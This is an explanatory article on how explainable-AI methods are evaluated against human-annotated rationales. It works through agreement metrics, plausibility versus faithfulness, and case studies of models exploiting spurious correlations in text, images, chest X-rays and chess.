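# Spurious correlations, unannotated evidence and the limits of human-annotated explanation benchmarks

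## What is an explanation benchmark built on human annotations?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to establish why a model produced a given output. It is needed because most current models are black boxes, meaning that anyone can see their inputs and outputs, but nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from the millions of learned numbers in between. An explanation method is a procedure for stating what a model's output depended on. Many such methods exist, and they can give conflicting accounts of the same decision, so researchers need a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

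A common way to evaluate a model's explanations is to compare them with human annotations. Annotators mark the part of each input that justifies the right answer, and an explanation scores well if it picks out the same part. The inputs, the annotations and a scoring rule together make up an explanation benchmark. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) collected 362 publications that proposed a measure of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups (VXAI is its shorthand for the evaluation of explainable AI). The measures in the largest group, which come from 119 publications, compare explanations with a reference included in the dataset, most often a human judgement.

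### One film review, two sets of words

Take a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and give it this invented review: "A slow start, but the two leads are marvellous together and the film never drags." The model answers "positive". That matches the gold label, which is the answer the dataset counts as correct. An annotator who has to justify the label highlights "are marvellous together" and "never drags". Those five words are the human rationale: the part of an input that a person marked as the reason for a label. (In some datasets people write their reason out as a sentence instead, and that counts as a rationale too.)

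The model returns only a probability, so someone has to work out afterwards which words it depended on. Feature attribution methods do this by scoring each part of the input, such as a word, pixel or graph node, for its importance to the output. Gradient methods measure how much the output changes when the numbers representing each word change very slightly. LIME, a well-known perturbation method, hides different words in many copies of the review, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple, readable model to the results. The weights of this simple model become the word scores. Other researchers use the original model's attention weights as scores, since these govern how much each word contributes when the model combines them.

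Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, instead search for a mask over the text such that the visible words keep the model confident in its answer, while the hidden words alone give it little support for that answer. The search also favours connected stretches of text, because people find scattered single words hard to accept as a reason. Their printed example is a real review of a comedy, several hundred words long, and much of it retells the plot. Finding the few phrases that express the reviewer's verdict is harder there than in a fifteen-word sentence.

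Suppose an attribution method gives the short review these scores:

| Word | Method's score | Annotator's mark |
|---|---|---|
| marvellous | 0.90 | yes |
| never | 0.60 | yes |
| together | 0.50 | yes |
| film | 0.40 | no |
| drags | 0.20 | yes |
| are | 0.10 | yes |
| each of the other nine words | below 0.10 | no |

If the researcher keeps the four highest-scoring words, the method's explanation is "marvellous together" and "film never". A benchmark repeats this comparison over hundreds or thousands of inputs.

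### From labelled data to a comparison

Building such a benchmark starts with inputs that already have labels. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reuses seven existing English datasets. One consists of film reviews. The other six cover checking claims against source texts, answering yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, reading comprehension, inferring a clinical trial's result from its report, answering commonsense questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Average input length ranges from 16 tokens (roughly, words or punctuation marks) for the sentence pairs to nearly 4,800 for the trial reports.

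For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) instead gathered new posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network, using lists of abusive terms. They paid crowd workers to label each post as hateful, offensive or normal. After a pilot round with 621 workers, 253 remained for the main task. Three workers labelled each of the 20,148 posts, and the majority label was final. The researchers excluded from their analysis the 919 posts on which all three workers disagreed.

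When the majority had labelled a post hateful or offensive, Mathew and colleagues then asked two or three annotators to highlight the words that could justify the label. Where possible, they sent the post back to the workers who had labelled it, but some highlights give one person's reasons for another person's label. Annotators highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post has 23. Normal posts have no highlights. To combine the annotators' highlights, the researchers turned each set into a row of ones and zeros, averaged the rows, and rescaled the values to sum to one. They call the result "ground truth attention".

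Most of the ERASER datasets came with highlights, but the annotators had followed different rules. In the sentence-pair data, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence if the pair was contradictory, but could mark words only in the second sentence if it was neutral. In the film reviews, they had marked enough evidence to support the label, but not necessarily all of it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore hired two fluent English speakers to mark all the evidence in the 200 test reviews, which took about five minutes a review. Medical professionals had to annotate the trial reports, which took them half an hour each.

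With images, researchers often reuse annotations made for another purpose instead of asking people to mark the evidence. Many image collections have bounding boxes, which are rectangles around each object, or segmentation masks, which trace the object pixel by pixel. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog", researchers use the dog's mask as the human rationale, even though the person who drew it was asked only where the dog is, not which part of the picture shows that it is a dog.

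Researchers train a model on the labels, run an explanation method on its predictions for test inputs, and measure how much the explanations overlap with the human marks. Often they score only part of the test data. DFKI, the German research centre that hosts the web version of the VXAI framework, repeats a 2022 recommendation by Fan and colleagues to score only inputs on which the model is correct and confident. This is meant to keep the model's mistakes from counting against the explanation method.

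Other groups also reuse the annotations for quite different models. In *BAGEL*, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) converted ERASER's film reviews into graphs to test explanations of graph neural networks, which operate on nodes and links. HateXplain is still in use, including in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) and *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), whose description of the dataset refers to a "ground truth of explainability".

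### How the agreement scores work

An agreement score is any number that measures the overlap between an explanation and a human rationale. The simplest scores count words. In the invented review, the method picked four words and the annotator marked five. Both chose the same three words, "marvellous", "together" and "never".

- Precision is the share of the method's words that the annotator also marked: 3/4 = 0.75.
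- Recall is the share of the annotator's words that the method found: 3/5 = 0.60.
- Token F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67. It is high only when both parts are high.
- Intersection-over-union (IoU) divides the number of shared words by the number of words in either set: 3/6 = 0.50.

F1 and IoU computed on the same two sets always rank explanations in the same order. The difference between them matters when IoU is used to compare phrases. DeYoung and colleagues count a phrase from the explanation as a match if its IoU with some human phrase is above 0.5, then compute an F1 over phrases, called IOU F1. "Marvellous together" shares two of three words with "are marvellous together", so its IoU is 0.67 and it matches. "Film never" shares one of three words with "never drags", so its IoU is 0.33 and it doesn't match. One of the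 explanation's two phrases and one of the two human phrases are matched, so the IOU F1 is 0.50.

The choice between these scores can reverse a ranking. The models that DeYoung and colleagues ran on the film reviews included a 2016 design in which one network selects words and a second classifies the review from those words alone. They trained it once with human highlights and once without. The version trained without highlights had a better token F1 (0.322 against 0.285) but a much worse IOU F1 (0.012 against 0.124). It had evidently found many of the right words, but almost never as phrases resembling those that annotators had marked.

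All the scores so far require a cut-off, and the choice of four words was arbitrary. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) needs no cut-off. We compute precision and recall for the top-scoring word, then for the top two words, and so on to the end of the list. AUPRC is the area under the curve when precision is plotted against recall. In the table above, the five marked words are at ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. Precision at those ranks is 1, 1, 1, 0.80 and 0.83. Averaging these values is a standard way to compute the area, and gives 0.93. The same explanation therefore scores 0.50, 0.67 or 0.93, depending on the measure.

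An AUPRC also needs to be compared with a baseline. On ERASER's commonsense questions, DeYoung and colleagues found that randomly assigned scores reached an AUPRC of 0.594, higher than LIME (0.544) and gradients (0.585). On the film reviews, random scores reached 0.259, and every explanation method did better.

The pointing game is less demanding than any of these. It checks whether the highest-scoring part of the input lies inside the region people marked, and the result for a dataset is the share of hits. Here "marvellous" has the top score and the annotator marked it, so the review counts as a hit. Researchers use the pointing game mostly on images, with boxes or masks as the region. If a dog covers 10,000 pixels and a heat map highlights 2,500 of them, all on the dog's head, the pointing game records a hit and precision is perfect, but recall and IoU are both only 0.25. Whether this is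 a good explanation depends on whether the classifier recognised the dog by its head, which the mask doesn't show.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can succeed in two distinct ways. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. These standard terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural language processing) by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who build on earlier authors. Some authors, including Dembinsky and colleagues, write "fidelity" instead of "faithfulness". Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) still arrange the evaluation of explanations under these two headings in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*.

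An explanation can easily be plausible without reflecting how a model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and attaches one to each of a classifier's decisions. These explanations may read very well, but nothing guarantees that they have any connection with how the classifier decided. Jacovi and Goldberg regard plausible explanations without this connection as possibly the worst case of all. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

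They derive two rules from this for measuring faithfulness. People should not judge the explanations, because they do not know how the model reasoned, which is why they need an explanation. The test also should not rely on gold labels, because a method ought to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and using the correct answer brings in people's ideas of what the model should have done. A benchmark of human rationales breaks both rules if anyone reads its scores as measurements of faithfulness.

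DeYoung and colleagues were aware of the distinction and included separate tests that compare the model only with itself. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words remain. If the model gives the whole review a 0.95 chance of being positive, 0.60 without the four highlighted words and 0.90 for those words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.35 (higher is better) and sufficiency is 0.05 (lower is better). These tests have a weakness when evidence is redundant, meaning that several parts of one input are each enough to settle the label. If "marvellous together" is deleted, the model may stay just as confident because of "never drags", even if it had been relying on the deleted words. DeYoung and colleagues call how to measure faithfulness an open question.

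Even so, when they used three methods to explain a single trained model on the film reviews, the methods ranked in opposite orders on the two qualities. Attention weights agreed best with the human highlights (AUPRC 0.417), followed by gradients (0.385) and LIME (0.280). On comprehensiveness, LIME scored highest (0.187), followed by gradients (0.142) and attention (0.129). A researcher who chose a method by its agreement score would have picked the one that did worst at finding the words whose removal changed the model's output.

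For this reason, Rathee and colleagues object to calling agreement with a reference "explanation accuracy". They argue that an explanation can resemble a human rationale without containing the model's own reasoning. In BAGEL, they instead use this agreement, which they call plausibility, to test how close the model's decision process, as revealed by the explanations, is to a person's. Mathew and colleagues interpret their results in a similar way. The most accurate classifier in their study, a version of the language model BERT, had an accuracy of 0.698 and a token F1 of 0.411 when they took its attention weights as the explanation. A smaller recurrent network had a lower accuracy, 0.629, but a higher token F1, 0.506. They concluded that a model that classifies well does not necessarily produce good explanations. However, the figures would be the same if BERT had relied on words that annotators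 did not mark and its attention weights had reflected this correctly.

### The assumption behind the comparison

DFKI's VXAI framework sorts dataset-based tests by where the reference explanation comes from. In some tests, the experimenter builds the deciding feature into the data, for example by generating images from simple shapes and letting one shape determine the label, or by inserting a trigger that switches the model's answer. Because the experimenter put this feature there, it is known in advance and serves as a planted ground truth. DFKI classes comparisons with it as tests of fidelity. In other tests, the reference comes from human judgement, recorded as highlights or as boxes and masks that stand in for them. DFKI classes these as tests of plausibility and calls them less reliable.

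According to DFKI, both kinds of test share the central assumption that "accurate model predictions imply alignment with the intended rationale". In the film review example, the model correctly predicted "positive", so it is assumed to have used the words that make the review positive. The annotator marked those words, so an explanation that points anywhere else is counted as wrong. The assumption that the model used those words is the basis for treating agreement with people as evidence that an explanation is true of the model, and for scoring only correct predictions. If the assumption is false, the 0.40 assigned to "film" might be an error of the explanation method or an accurate report about the model, and the agreement score is the same in both cases.

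It can fail because the model relies on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the collected data but not in the situations the model is meant for. A well-known example is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. In the film data, perhaps people who enjoyed what they saw happened to write "film" while disappointed people wrote "movie". A model could learn this difference and answer correctly without using the annotator's five words.

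It can also fail when the model's reason is good but no annotator marked it. In this collection of reviews and in others, the word "but" after a complaint usually introduces praise. A model that gave weight to "but" would be using unannotated valid evidence, meaning features that support the label wherever the task applies and that the human rationale leaves out. A faithful explanation would include the word, which would lower its precision.

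## How do we know that models rely on spurious correlations?

Training adjusts a classifier to predict the labels in the collected data, but doesn't check which features it uses to do so. At each step, a program compares the model's outputs with those labels, computes the loss (a number that grows as the predictions get worse), and slightly changes the model's internal numbers to reduce it. Any feature that helps predict the labels can lower the loss, whether it belongs to the task or is an accident of how the examples were collected.

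In the film review example, suppose "film" appears in 20% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones, and the collection has equally many of each. If we know only that a review contains the word, its chance of being positive is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.10), or two in three. A model that slightly raises the positive score whenever the word appears will do better on reviews whose other words don't make clear whether they are positive or negative. On a website where happy and disappointed reviewers use the word equally often, the same adjustment only adds errors.

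The usual test doesn't reveal that a model relies on the word "film". Researchers normally shuffle the collection of reviews, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest. This exposes a model that has merely memorised individual reviews, because the test reviews are new to it. But "film" is also twice as common in the positive test reviews as in the negative ones, so relying on it raises the test score. Researchers often call such a feature a shortcut.

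In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) simulated spurious correlations by adding ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both. They then trained pairs of classifiers until they had pairs whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1% on the validation data but by at least 5% on the test data. Validation accuracy therefore could not be used to identify the better classifier in each pair.

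### LIME and the newsgroup posts

LIME comes from the same paper. The simple model that it fits to the altered copies of a document is linear, which means a weighted sum over the words that are present. Copies that resemble the original count for more. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises the sum, over all copies z, of

π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the black box's output and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the weight of the copy. D is the copy's distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. A cap on the number of words keeps the result short enough to read. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead of removing words.

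LIME's explanation describes the model's behaviour only near the input being explained, and only in terms of parts that LIME can remove. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of image patches can't express that reason, because the tone covers the whole picture.

"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro et al., 2016) applied LIME to a classifier that sorted posts from 20 Newsgroups, a standard dataset of online discussions, into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94.0% of the held-out posts, but for one of them LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Deleting the posts' headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted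 often.

To find out how much this mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects from outside the newsgroups. They also trained a second classifier of the same type after removing many of the features they did not expect to generalize.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-back newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
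| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier did only slightly better than chance there. Shortcuts may not explain all of its fall from 94.0% to 57.3%, since web pages differ from discussion posts in length and style, and the cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 points. The better evidence is that removing the suspect features made the classifier worse on the posts but better on the web pages, which is what we would expect if those features worked only in the newsgroups.

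People without training in machine learning could spot the problem once they saw explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers the six most important words in each of six documents, for both classifiers side by side, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. They tested each combination of explanation method and document selection method on 100 workers. Most workers chose the cleaned classifier in every version, and more did so with LIME than with a simpler method that removes words one at a time.

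In a further experiment, workers deleted words they thought irrelevant from the worse classifier's vocabulary, and the researchers retrained it. Ten workers took part in the first round, producing ten classifiers. Five new workers then continued from each of these, and after one more round there were 250 classifiers. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of a worker's time on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although no worker had seen those pages.

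Examining the data and the model's errors had not been enough to reveal the problem before. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not work on other data, and participants in an earlier study had missed it even after looking at many mistakes.

### The wolves and the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad classifier, which told wolves from huskies by the snow. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

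Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning, saw ten predictions from a classifier that labelled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight were correct. The other two were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it made its decisions. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

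After seeing the explanations, the number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change may come from having a second look. Nearly half had also suspected the snow before they saw any explanation, which is not surprising because both errors suggested it.

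The study shows that people can detect a shortcut when an explanation displays it. It doesn't show that shortcuts are common, because a model trained on 20 photographs chosen to produce a shortcut was almost bound to learn one. Evidence that they are common has to come from models that researchers trained in the ordinary way on data they had no reason to suspect.

### A source tag on the horse photographs

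Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to subtle facial expressions of the people asking the questions, and he failed when he could not see their faces.

The standard machine-learning example also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) studied two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local patterns of light and dark for a linear classifier.

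The network was better overall, with a mean average precision (a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks the right images above the wrong ones) of 72.1%, against 60.0% for the older classifier. The two were almost level on horses, at 81.6% and 80.5%, but the older classifier was more than 24 points behind on sheep.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to find which pixels two classifiers relied on to recognize horses. This method divides a model's output score among the parts that produced it, layer by layer, back to the pixels, so that the pixel scores add up to the output score. The neural network's high scores were on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were often on a small line of text in the bottom left corner giving the photograph's source. About 20% of the horse photographs carried a tag like this, which nobody had noticed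 in almost a decade of using the dataset.

A heat map could misrepresent the model, so the researchers also edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier labelled the picture "horse". These interventions are stronger evidence than the heat map alone because they depend only on the model's inputs and outputs.

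The same classifier used other shortcuts besides the tag. It recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Many of the horse photographs without a tag came from riding competitions, and in those it relied on the hurdles. A hurdle or a line of text is easier to learn than a horse because it looks much the same each time, while horses vary in colour, pose and position.

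The neural network also relied on a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded oblong ones by repeating the pixels at the edges. For aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue border, which the network had learned to use as evidence. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this shortcut when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it only after automatically grouping the heat maps by similarity, which brought together the aeroplanes that the network had recognised by their borders. Inspecting a few explanations for each class can therefore miss shortcuts.

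### Sentence pairs

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. To build a large dataset for this task, Stanford researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis of each type. ERASER's sentence pairs come from this dataset.

Natural language inference means judging whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, so it should require reading the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got about 67% right, compared with about a third for guessing. Workers asked to write a contradiction often used words like "nobody" or "sleeping", so the classifier could use the wording to predict the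 label. The same approach got about 53% on MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts.

A hypothesis-only baseline of this kind shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. Testing that requires examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built such a test for a different shortcut in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. In most inference data, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise usually follows from it. Their dataset, HANS, contains many pairs in which it does not. For instance, "The judge thanked the lawyer" uses only words from "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" but doesn't follow from it.

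Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, did well on its ordinary test set, but all four scored far below chance on the HANS pairs where word overlap was misleading. A model that simply found the sentences difficult would have scored near 50%, so the much lower scores mean that the models were following the overlap.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this type and checked what the models had learned. The team trained and audited hundreds of slightly different models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*.

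Like the earlier groups, DeGrave and colleagues took their positive training images from an online repository of 408 X-rays, mostly copied from the figures of scientific papers and other web sources. The negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as cropping, contrast or lettering, therefore predicted the label perfectly.

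The models performed very well on held-back images from the same two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on the Spanish data, where they expected fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region. These models also did well on their own test images and badly on the other dataset.

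The researchers tested several other possible causes of the drop. Simpler models showed the same gap, so it was not caused by one network being too flexible. The task itself might also have changed. X-rays printed in journals probably show unusually clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

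Heat maps for the models sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and the laterality marker, a letter that labels the patient's left or right side. The style of the marker differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers of one positive and one negative X-ray. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one.

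For comparison, they then swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. Only four swaps raised the negative image's score more than the marker had, and none lowered the positive image's score as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the model's score for COVID-19.

Testing on data from another hospital can miss shortcuts too. Patients' position differed between positive and negative cases in a similar way in both datasets, so a model that used it would keep some of its accuracy in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of the disease, because half of the performance disappeared on outside data and some of the rest probably depended on shortcuts that both datasets shared. They did not measure this minority share directly, but it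 was not zero. When they trained another network to make negative X-rays look positive, it changed the lungs in medically plausible ways as well as the markers.

The shortcuts available to a model depend heavily on how its dataset was assembled. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 follow-up, used networks trained to detect differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays. It found both differences in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists had assembled, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could contain other shortcuts. Radiology researchers still consider shortcuts a problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names them as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable models.

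### Does broader training solve the problem?

The experiments so far date from 2016 to 2023, and most of the models learned one narrow task from one collection. Current models learn from far more varied data, which ought to help. If a feature predicts the label in only one source, relying on it lowers accuracy on the others during training. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, their neural network relied less on the tag than their other classifier did because it had already learned from ImageNet what horses look like.

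But the same network later used the blue borders. The main X-ray models were also pretrained on ImageNet, and they still learned to use the markers. Pretraining on varied data does not stop a model from later learning a shortcut from a narrow dataset.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) looks for this kind of dependence inside image classifiers. The researchers start with a list of concepts, such as "harbour" and "forest", and locate each as a direction in the network's internal representation of an image. They then erase concepts from the representation and check whether the prediction changes. A set of concepts is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when they erase every other concept on the list. "Harbour" alone was sufficient for some correctly classified ships, and "forest" alone was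 sufficient for some deer. They found different sufficient sets for other images of the same class.

This suggests that networks can make correct predictions from an object's surroundings, as with the water and boats in 2019. But erasing a concept inside a network is a less direct test than editing the tag out of a photograph. A network that has mostly seen harbours with ships in them may represent the two in overlapping ways, so some trace of the ship may remain after the erasure. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that erasing one concept can alter others. The three networks they tested, CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19, are also years older than the leading models of 2026. The study supports the view that context still matters in widely used image classifiers, but it can't show how often the newest systems depend on shortcuts.

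### A shortcut that the data did not contain

In all the cases above, the spurious link was already in the data, and more careful collection could in principle have removed it. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a spurious link that can arise during training even when the data are clean. It affects models that select their own explanation, including the 2016 design that DeYoung and colleagues ran on the film reviews. In these models, one network (the selector) selects words from the text, another (the predictor) classifies the text from those words, and the two train together to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

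This design is attractive because the predictor can use only the selected words, so they seem certain to be a faithful explanation. But the selector receives the full text, and its choice of words can itself carry information.

Suppose every review in a collection contains both a full stop and a comma, and half of the reviews are positive. Neither mark's presence helps predict the label. But if the selector passes on only a full stop when the review is positive and only a comma when it is negative, the selected mark always matches the label. The predictor can then be right every time, with a punctuation mark as the explanation for each decision.

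The label Y is independent of the punctuation T in the data, so P(Y | T) = P(Y). But the predictor learns only from the text that the selector g chooses, and P(Y | T, g) can be quite different. This correlation can arise without anyone designing it. If the selector happens to choose full stops slightly more often from positive reviews early in training, the predictor starts to treat them as a positive sign, which rewards the selector for choosing them from positive reviews even more often. In a real example that Liu and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, the selector's whole explanation for a positive verdict on a beer's appearance was a full stop.

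In their first experiment, the researchers removed accuracy from the selector's training objective, so it passed on an essentially random 10% of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. To check whether the fragments contained enough real evidence to explain this, the researchers gave them to a different predictor, trained on full reviews, which reached only about 58%. The first predictor must have found other patterns in the fragments. However, its high accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, so it had largely learned coincidences in the training set. The experiment shows that a predictor will readily use meaningless fragments, but it does not show that the two networks develop a code that works on new texts.

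In a second, more direct test, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker, a third network that selects words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, for example, the attacker can get a negative review labelled positive by selecting a full stop from it. The attacker succeeded very often against the standard design. Some of these successes may not be evidence of spurious correlations, since a negative review can contain real praise.

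The researchers then trained the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, giving each label a probability of one half. The attacker's success rate fell to around 50%, about what random answers would produce. The predictor's accuracy on ordinary selections rose in eight of nine settings with beer reviews and stayed the same in the other, whereas it should have fallen if the predictor had lost real evidence.

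The selected words also overlapped more with human rationales in all nine. For hotel reviews about service, token F1 rose from 0.335 to 0.471, while accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.0%. Each of these text results comes from a single random seed, so the exact gains are uncertain. But the selector and predictor had evidently used the words about service much less than their original 97.5% accuracy would suggest.

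## Can a model be right for valid reasons that nobody annotated?

An explanation that leaves out the annotated words does not prove that the model took a shortcut. In the film review, including "but", which is valid evidence, lowers a faithful explanation's precision as much as including "film", which is not. The agreement score doesn't show which kind of word the model used, so we need another test.

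### Testing whether a feature is valid

One option is to test the model on data from a different source. On a second website, "film" may not predict the label, while a "but" after a complaint should still indicate praise. Researchers tested newsgroup classifiers on web pages, and X-ray models on Spanish patients, for the same reason. The test can't expose a shortcut that both sources share, such as the patients' position in the two X-ray collections.

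We can also edit the feature and leave everything else alone. If we replace "film" with "movie", the review is still positive, so a model that changes its answer was relying on a word that doesn't affect the correct answer. A good model should, however, respond if we swap the clauses on either side of "but". "The film drags, but the leads are marvellous" is a recommendation, while "The leads are marvellous, but the film drags" uses the same words and is closer to a warning.

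If editing a feature changes the model's output, the model uses that feature. If the edit also changes the correct label, the feature is a valid reason for the label. When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted a source tag onto a picture of a car, the model's answer changed to "horse", although the correct answer was still "car".

Editing works best when the label describes the input itself, such as the verdict of a review. The label of a chest X-ray describes the patient, so painting over a shadow on the lung doesn't change the correct label, even though the shadow is valid evidence of disease. For labels like this, researchers have to rely on data from new sources and on what they know about how the disease affects the body.

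### Thirty million chess positions

Chess is a good place to look for valid evidence that nobody marked, because a short program can compute the correct label of any position, including an edited one. In *Check Mate*, Mücke and Pfahler (2022) built a chess benchmark with three classes. A position is "check" if an enemy piece is attacking the player's king and the player has a legal move, "checkmate" if the king is attacked and the player has no legal move, and "no check" otherwise.

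Mücke and Pfahler took random positions from games that people played on the website Lichess in May 2021. They used only games that ended in checkmate and skipped the first ten moves of each. Most positions in a game are not checks, so they sampled the rarer classes more heavily and ended up with 30 million positions, about 10 million per class. A program then marked the squares that explain each label:

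| Class | Squares in the mask | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Every square that an enemy piece could move to or capture on | The king is not on any of them |
| Check | The start and end squares of every legal move | A legal move exists, so it isn't checkmate |
| Checkmate | Every piece whose removal would end the checkmate | The checkmate depends on each of them |

They call these masks "near ground-truth" because many other explanations would be equally valid. For instance, the type of mask they chose for "no check" would also explain a check, because a king in check would be on one of the marked squares.

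They trained a neural network with 782,851 parameters on the positions. Its input is twelve 8 × 8 grids, one for each type and colour of piece, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands and a 0 everywhere else. The network classified 99.02% of 10,000 held-out positions correctly.

Mücke and Pfahler then applied several attribution methods. For each square, they kept the strongest of its twelve scores and compared the resulting map with the mask. One of their measures is the correlation distance, 1 minus the correlation between the map and the mask. It is 0 for a perfect match, 1 if there is no correlation, and above 1 if the method tends to score the unmarked squares higher.

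| Method | Checkmate | Check | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.05 | 0.62 | 1.02 |
| Input × gradient | 0.28 | 0.61 | 1.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Gradient alone | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

No method came close to matching the "no check" masks. Mücke and Pfahler infer that the model uses other criteria to recognise these positions. That may well be true, but the mismatch has several other possible causes.

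The first three methods in the table may be unable to match this mask whatever the network does. The "no check" mask covers many empty squares, and every entry for an empty square is 0. Input × gradient multiplies each entry by its gradient, so it always gives an empty square a score of 0. Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′ and scores each entry as

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average gradient on the way from x′ to x

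Feature ablation resets one entry at a time to the baseline and records how the output changes. If the baseline is an empty board, the recorded change is also 0 for every empty square, because resetting a 0 to 0 changes nothing. Mücke and Pfahler don't state which baseline they used, but all zeros is a common choice.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the other two methods can give empty squares a score. Their distances were slightly better, at 0.95 and 0.92, but still mean almost no correlation.

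However, even a network that followed the rules perfectly might not match the mask. We can find out whether a king is in check by starting from the king and looking outwards along the rows, columns and diagonals for an attacker, then checking for knights and pawns. This always gives the right answer, without listing every square the enemy controls. A gradient on an empty square measures how the output would respond to a piece appearing there. If a network works outwards from the king, we would therefore expect high scores near the king and along those lines, but most of the squares in the mask are elsewhere.

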